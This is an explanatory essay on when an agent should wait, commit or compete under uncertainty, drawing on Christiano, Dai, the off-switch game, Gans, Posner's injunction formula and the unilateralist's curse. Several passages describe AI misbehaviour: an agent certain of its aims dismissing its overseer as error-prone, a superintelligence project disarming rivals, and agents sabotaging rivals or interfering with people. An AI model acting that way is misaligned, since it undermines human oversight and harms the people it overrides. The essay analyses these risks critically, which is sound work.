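| A's move | What happens | Value to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | 60% chance that A wins, 40% that both lose | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses: 60% chance that B wins, 40% that both lose | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

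A should surrender. It has the same button as B and the first chance to use it, but it loses because a disaster would be worse for A than for B. Without the buttons, the even contest would be worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. Giving both players the same dangerous option lowers A's payoff to 2 and doubles B's to 3.

A gives in only because it finds B's victory tolerable. If A valued that victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button and accept a 40 per cent chance of ruin. The trustee's and the council's decisions also depend on how bad the rival's choice would be.

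Taylor's proof doesn't apply here because the players' total payoff isn't fixed. It is 5 if B wins, 3 if A wins and 0 if both lose. Christiano had already described a similar problem in bargaining. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half. The majority can't copy this strategy because most of what it would threaten to destroy is already its own. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem was.

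He was less worried about agents who take risks that cautious ones would avoid, because he thought extinction was more likely to come from somebody trying to kill everyone than from an accident. But he acknowledged that this depends on the available technology and that he could easily be wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms, a large risk of accidental disaster can build up even when nobody wants a disaster.

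Defenders of the assumption reply to Dai that if people could build AI that did what they wanted, they would compete in the long run mostly over a nearly fixed stock of resources in space. Dai disagrees, because rivals might destroy some of those resources in a war or use them up in a race to claim more. In another of his examples, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend a and b, their shares of the second galaxy are a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). Each player's best response is to spend half of what it owns. They then divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each, compared with 1 each if they had agreed to split it without competing.

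The race wastes a quarter of everything but leaves the players' shares equal, so both would gain from an agreement to prevent the waste, and they could make one. The amount wasted depends on whether spending more secures more territory. Dai's critics think a tiny fraction of a galaxy's energy might be enough to send ships at close to the highest useful speed, in which case the players would waste very little.

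Agreement is harder with a rival that values expansion for its own sake. Some writers call such values "locust-like". This rival might consume a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. People saving the galaxy for a later decision couldn't copy that strategy without destroying what they were competing for, and they couldn't offer the rival a slower race that it would prefer.

### Pausing competition or keeping it separate

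Competition can also change the people who are supposed to decide later. Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, argues that competition pushes people to become good at winning fights, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt ideologies because they spread well. Deliberation should instead help people become who they want to be and reach views they really believe.

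Two rivals, whom Christiano calls Alice and Bob, could pause their competition while they think. They would have to stop fighting and also stop any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doesn't dismiss such a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain enough to need a stopgap. His alternative, decoupling, lets Alice and Bob continue to compete while they try to keep the competition from affecting what they decide.

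Without AI, people can gather influence now and settle their aims later only to a limited extent. If they compete for years and plan to think afterward, they will be different people by then. With AI, they could delegate making money, fighting and keeping themselves safe. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the influence they had gained.

Christiano admits that persuasion is difficult to keep separate. Alice and Bob need to talk to share what they know and resolve disagreements. But the same conversations give each a chance to manipulate the other, and a reason to become smarter faster to do it better. They could think separately for a long time, but either might turn hostile before they meet again.

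Two agents would find it easier to agree on how to share resources before they knew who was winning. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 90 per cent of the resources and leaving the other with 10, and each values a share at its square root, so that each additional resource adds less value. The gamble is then worth (0.95 + 0.32)/2 = 0.63 to each of them, while a guaranteed half is worth 0.71, so both would agree in advance to share equally. Once the outcome is known, sharing equally would reduce the winner's value from 0.95 to 0.71.

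Owners who deliberate slowly can miss this chance, because their AIs may settle the contest before the owners have agreed on anything. Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could quickly make a minimal agreement, such as a promise not to look at the result until they had worked out a fuller agreement. He calls such ideas "pretty weird" and doesn't claim to have a solution.

### How long would people have to think?

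If the only loss were the delay in settling space, people could take their time deciding. Christiano estimates this loss at about a billionth of the future's value per year, which is about five and a half times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. He originally imagined deliberation taking ten years or more, perhaps as much as a generation.

A reader of the essay pointed out that rivals might start launching spacecraft much sooner, and Christiano conceded that ten years "might just not be realistic". His best single guess was that AIs would quickly negotiate agreements to protect slower people from falling far behind, and that many people would then decide over years or decades. He didn't consider even this outcome very likely.

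That concession weakens the case for decoupling as an alternative to a pause. If slow thinkers keep their share only because faster competitors have agreed to protect it, decoupling requires some of the same trust and enforcement as a pause. It may require less of both, because the competitors could keep developing technology and earning money.

### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano also worries that too much decoupling could leave influence with people who deliberate badly. Competition takes influence away from people who never think about how to use it, communities that consistently reason badly, and people careless enough to build an AI that turns against them. If they all kept their resources, they might devote a large part of the future to projects that nobody really likes.

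Dai argues that today's standards of reasoning, which came from the European Enlightenment, spread largely because societies adopted them after conquest, or to avoid conquest and keep up with richer neighbors. He suspects that without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Another reader asked what would motivate people to think and argue if AIs did their competing for them, since much of today's debate is a way to gain status and allies.

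Dai expects bad deliberation to destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses about 20 per cent. He attributes half of that loss to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and thinks competition might prevent half of those. On his figures, removing competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's potential value.

Neither Dai nor Christiano has much evidence. Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, though he mentioned people close to him whom he couldn't talk out of believing that a US election was stolen. Christiano sees little sign of lasting decline in history, and notes that when societies did go backward, threats of violence and insecure property often played a part. But no people in history have been permanently safe from competition, so the historical record can't settle the question.

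If Dai is even roughly right, how well people decide matters more than how much influence they keep. In the earlier example, people met their present needs and their share fell from 99 to 91 per cent. By Dai's estimate, they would lose several times as much by thinking badly about what to do with the rest.

Christiano mainly worries that people might use AI to lock in a poor view before they have a chance to correct it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. An agent that wanted to keep its options open could start by refusing to let its AI make its own current opinions permanent.

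### Does gathering influence close off other options?

An agent may be able to give away its influence later, but it can't always undo what it did to gain it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, which it calls speculative. The first project to develop superintelligence might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project might see this as keeping its options open, but everyone else would lose theirs and could regain power only if the project chose to return it.

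Some readings of an agent's instructions may also forbid the most effective ways of gaining influence. A donor who wanted to help the town might have objected to a trustee who raised money by evicting tenants. Dai has asked how he could copy an AI's strategy if he considered it unethical, and gives his own failure to invest in AI companies as a similar case. An agent that is unsure what its instructions require should therefore also be unsure whether they allow some ways of gaining influence.

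Rivals have reason to be alarmed even if the agent's intentions are good. They can bargain with someone whose aims are known and limited, but an undecided agent can't tell them what it will eventually do with its power.

Influence that is equally useful for a clinic and an archive is worth the same to both trustees, so the uncertain one has just as much reason to compete for it. In the earlier race between the trustees, by contrast, uncertainty about the donor's wishes weakened the incentive to compete by cutting the value of acting first from 150 to 30.

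Forms of influence that take nothing from others are less likely to provoke them. Repairing the roof, for example, takes nothing from a developer. With the decay stopped and the chance of foreclosure still at 30 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 × 58 = 40.6 before the cost of the repairs, barely more than converting at once. Winning friends on the council could raise the value of waiting to 52.2, but it could also lead a developer to bring its own plans forward. If that raised the chance of foreclosure to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth only 29, and the trustee would have done better to repair the roof quietly or to open the clinic at the start.

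## What can an agent do besides waiting or committing?

Besides repairing the building and gathering money and allies, the trustee could reduce the drawbacks or risks of waiting. It could ask somebody who knew the donor, treat patients elsewhere for a year, get a court to stop the developer, or decide now which events would end the wait.

### Asking before acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off. A robot that is switched off achieves nothing, so the model gives that outcome a value of 0.

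Suppose a robot's action is worth 100 to a person with probability 0.6 and minus 50 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average. If the robot asks her first and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is 20 more than acting at once.

In general, the gain from asking is the smaller of two amounts:

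- the chance that the action is good, multiplied by how good it would be (60 here),
- the chance that it is bad, multiplied by how bad it would be (20 here).

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by asking a person who always chooses correctly. In this example the robot would act without asking, so asking helps only by preventing a mistake. As in Bernanke's bad news principle, doubling the prize to 200 would leave the gain from asking at 20. If the action had only a 20 per cent chance of being good, the robot would do nothing without asking, and asking would help by allowing a good action.

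The game has no penalty for asking, but real people take time to answer. With a penalty, the robot in the main example should ask only if the penalty is below 20. If it is 10 for every question, the robot should ask when the chance that the action is good is between 10 and 80 per cent. Above that range it should act, and below it drop the idea. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much doubt will ask so often that it is of little use.

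The person may also answer wrongly. If she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, asking is worth 52. If she does so one time in four, it is worth 40, the same as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent may wrongly judge the person in charge to be as unreliable as a toddler. If it is certain of its aims, it will see any disagreement as that person's error.

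The trustee has more to gain from an answer than the robot does, because a trustee who learns that the donor didn't want a clinic can open the archive instead, while a robot that hears "no" does nothing. A reliable answer today is worth 60 to the trustee. An answer from a relative of the donor who is right four times in five would still be worth 30.

The trustee might also pay the solicitor to release the letters early. If the letters have only a 30 per cent chance of containing the answer, reading them today would be worth 58, compared with 40 for converting at once, so the trustee should pay up to 18 for their early release.

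### Relieving the harm and leaving the choice open

Sometimes an agent can deal with the harm of waiting separately from the irreversible choice. In the example where the readings disagreed about delay, a year without a clinic lost 80 in value if the donor wanted a clinic and nothing if the donor wanted an archive. Waiting was worth 22, less than the 40 for converting the building.

Suppose the trustee rents a shop and runs a small clinic there for the year. This costs 10 on either reading and prevents 60 of the 80 in harm. Waiting is then worth 40 on reading A and 60 on reading B, a weighted average of 48, so waiting becomes the better choice.

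The rented shop also lets the trustee be much less precise about how to weigh the two readings against each other, a comparison that philosophers don't know how to make. Without the shop, waiting is best only if the stakes on reading B count between 1.4 and 2 times as much as those on reading A, but with it the range is about 0.8 to 3.4. The range widens because the relief removes most of the harm on which the readings differ.

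Temporary relief can become hard to end. Patients may come to depend on the shop, and closing it after a year might do far more harm than never opening it. The trustee should include that harm in the 10. Relief also doesn't stop a developer from taking the building.

Converting half the building now and deciding about the rest later is worthwhile if the first few rooms would do most of the good, or if opening them would teach the trustee something it couldn't learn by waiting. Otherwise, if the benefit is proportional to the floor space, this plan is worth the average of converting everything now and waiting, so it can't beat the better of the two.

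### When only trying brings information

Unlike the donor's letters, which will arrive whatever the trustee does, some information appears only after somebody acts. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) studies a regulator who can discover a technology's harms only by letting people use it. The paper covers harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, not extinction.

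The model has two periods. Using the technology everywhere brings a benefit B in each period, but with probability p it also does damage D, which is larger than B. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so only full use is certain to show whether it is harmful. Let v be the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

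If the regulator can withdraw the technology, full use from the start is worth

B − pD + v(1 − p)B.

The last term is the benefit of continuing once the technology has proved safe. The whole expression is positive when p is below (1 + v)B/(D + vB). (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) With B = 1, D = 3 and v = 0.9, the limit is 49 per cent. If the regulator learned nothing from use, the limit would be 33 per cent. When p is between these limits, the regulator should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe.

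If the regulator can't withdraw the technology from anyone who has adopted it, a partial trial can be better than either extreme. Working through Gans's payoffs with the same numbers gives these results:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best initial use if the regulator can withdraw it | Best initial use if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 30% | Everywhere | 59% of the economy |
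| 35% | Everywhere | 46% of the economy |
| 45% | Everywhere | None |
| 55% | None | None |

The value of what the regulator learns from an irreversible trial is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the economy in the trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal harm, but it leaves less of the economy to protect. If the trial covers the whole economy, the regulator will discover any harm too late to prevent it.

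Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude more cautiously that adoption should begin slowly and speed up later. Gans attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". An agent choosing between a pause and a trial should therefore first consider where its information will come from. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, a trial adds risk for little benefit, but if they can't, a pause delays the benefits without teaching the agent anything about the harm.

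An agent that tries one option may also learn nothing about its alternative. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers two competing technologies, each of which might be harmful. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent for each. If everyone uses the first and no harm appears, its risk falls to zero, but the second's stays at 30 per cent. If half the economy uses one technology and half uses the other, and no harm appears, both risks fall to about 18 per cent.

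Gans's model assumes that harm may become apparent within one period, but real harms can take much longer. Gans mentions Thomas Midgley, the chemist who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Manufacturers sold both for decades before governments acted on the damage to health and the ozone layer. By then industries had come to depend on them, and technologies that had looked easy to withdraw at the start had become expensive to replace.

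The trustee would learn no more about the donor's wishes from a trial clinic than from a clinic in another town. A trial helps reduce uncertainty about someone's aims only if that person can see the result and respond.

### Asking a court to hold things still

An agent may be able to have a rival who is about to act stopped until the question is settled. Courts do this with a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one party to a dispute before trial. Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the injunction's main purpose is to protect the remedies a court may need later. For example, a final judgment is little use to the winner if the loser has already demolished a disputed house or exported a disputed Vermeer painting.

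The judge has to decide before hearing all the evidence. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, defends the traditional approach, in which the judge considers both who is likely to win and what irreparable injury a wrong decision would do to either side's rights. The aim is to keep that irreparable loss as small as possible. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this aim into a formula. A judge should grant the order only if

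P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to other people counts on whichever side causes it.

Suppose a developer claims to own the trustee's building and plans to demolish it next week. The trustee asks a judge to halt the demolition until the trial, which is a year away and which the trustee has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Demolition would do irreparable harm of 150, and a year's delay would cost the developer 60. Refusing the order has an expected loss of 0.4 × 150 = 60, and granting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 60 = 36. The judge should therefore grant the order, even though the trustee will probably lose the case. With these figures, the order is justified if the trustee's chance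 of winning is above about 29 per cent.

A claimant usually has to post a bond, which is money set aside to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. If the trustee's bond covers 40 of the developer's 60 in harm, only 20 is irreparable, and the trustee needs only a 12 per cent chance of winning. The bond also discourages claimants from asking for orders they don't deserve, since they pay for the mistake.

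In Posner's case, Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had dropped its American distributor. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. Posner considered its loss irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't pay damages later. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses. The appeals court upheld the order.

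Judge Swygert dissented, partly because the order might have helped destroy a company whose value no bond could measure. He also complained that the majority never applied its own formula: "We are never told how to measure P or Hp or Hd." Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* links the formula to Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate what is right by adding up pleasures and pains. Posner had already conceded that judges usually can't quantify the formula's factors, and said he was offering an aid to analysis rather than a new legal standard.

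The legal scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, argues more fundamentally that no single number could represent any letter in the formula, even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments whose probabilities keep changing. He accepts that the formula shows how the factors relate, but thinks judges should weigh them in words, such as "severe harm" and "strong case". His objection applies equally to the trustee's 100 and minus 50. Such numbers are useful for finding which assumption decides the answer, but an agent shouldn't rely on a result that a small change in one of them would alter.

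The formula also doesn't account for learning. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are special because the court will be able to reconsider, and that judges should therefore weigh the option value of each preliminary choice. Suppose the trustee's chance of winning is only 25 per cent. Refusing the order has an expected cost of 37.5 and granting it for a year has an expected cost of 45, so the judge should refuse it. But if a search of the land records would settle the ownership in three months, an order for that period would cost the developer 15 instead of 60. Its expected cost is 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, so the judge should grant it. Posner's formula gives the right answer for each order, but it doesn't identify the shorter order as an option, so the judge has to do that.

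Bray recommends that judges put time limits on their orders and set milestones for reviewing them. If someone challenges a new government rule, Bray prefers an order that protects only the challenger, because the court can then see how the rule affects everyone else. Bray warns that judges who predict the winner early tend to stick to their prediction. Judges should therefore give less weight to who seems likely to win and more to harm they could not repair afterward.

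Some American courts balance harms less flexibly. In *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, Lynch (2023) criticizes several appeals courts for adopting a stricter test after the Supreme Court decided *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

### Stopping others without a court

An agent might apply Posner's formula itself and stop a rival by force or sabotage. But it would be judging its own case, usually without hearing the rival's evidence or posting a bond, and no appeals court could overturn its decision if it overestimated its chance of being right.

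The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have shown that trying to preserve options can lead an agent to interfere with others. In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi toward a person who is going to eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tries to prevent every loss of options will take it off the belt, depriving the person of a meal even though the agent was supposed to avoid causing damage.

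Their remedy is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to save it. But the roof would also have leaked if the trustee had done nothing, so this rule alone would give the trustee no reason to repair it. The trustee also needs the principle that it is responsible for the building but not for other people's choices, which allows it to repair the roof and sue the developer but not to slash the developer's tires.

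Even well-meaning agents can do harm when each can act alone, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose nine agents could each stop a beneficial project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If each follows its own judgment, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one stops the project. If they act only by majority vote, that chance falls to less than 0.1 per cent. Voting helps less if they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

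The same calculation applies when nine agents could each commit everybody to an irreversible choice. The group then waits only as long as its most confident member does. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent give weight to the others' views before acting alone, for instance by following the majority. If one agent wants to act and all the others hold back, their restraint is evidence that it has made a mistake.

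A temporary block does less damage than a permanent one if the agent is wrong, but nine agents taking turns could block a good project for years. An agent should therefore first try to persuade a body with authority over both sides. Rivals in different countries may have no such body, and would then need the kind of agreement discussed earlier.

### Choosing in advance what will end the wait

An agent that can't stop a rival may still be able to react in time. Suppose the trustee is certain to learn the answer from the letters, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer will take the building first and leave the town with nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. If the developer has to apply for planning permission, the trustee could wait and convert the building as soon as it sees an application. The town would then get 40 instead of nothing in those cases, and waiting would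 be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82.

Such a trigger can reverse the decision in harder cases. With the doubtful letters and the decay included, waiting was worth 36.5 and converting at once was worth 40. A reliable trigger adds about 11 to the value of waiting, even if 10 per cent has already been lost to decay, bringing it to about 47. The trigger needs to work only about one time in three for waiting to be better.

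A trigger works only if the trustee can convert the building after the warning and before the loss. The trustee should have plans drawn up and a builder ready before it starts waiting, and subtract their cost from the value of waiting. A trigger doesn't protect against fire, which comes without such a warning.

False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. Each time the trustee converts because of an application that would have come to nothing, it loses the 60 it would have gained by waiting for the letters. A trustee that converts at every rumor does no better than one that converts at the start. If false alarms occurred in half of the years when no developer was really coming, the value of waiting with certain letters would fall from 82 to 61.

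The danger grows when rivals watch each other. Suppose two rivals each plan to act as soon as the other moves, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other has moved. The chance that one acts by mistake and the other responds is then almost 10 per cent a year, and just over 50 per cent over seven years. They can reduce this risk by requiring two independent signs before acting, or by asking the rival directly, if they have time.

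Announcing the trigger may deter a rival, because a developer who knows that an application will cause the trustee to convert has less reason to apply. But the developer may instead prepare in secret, so that the warning comes later or not at all. The trustee should announce its plan only if the law or the size of the project would make secrecy difficult.

An agent can also set a date to end the wait. Without one, it can keep waiting from habit long after the evidence has stopped coming. A rival's move leaves little time for thought, so the agent should choose its response beforehand. By a set date, however, the agent may have learned a good deal and usually has time to use it, so it is better to promise to decide again then than to promise a particular choice. Bray's time-limited orders work this way. The order lapses, and a claimant who wants more time has to show the judge what has changed.
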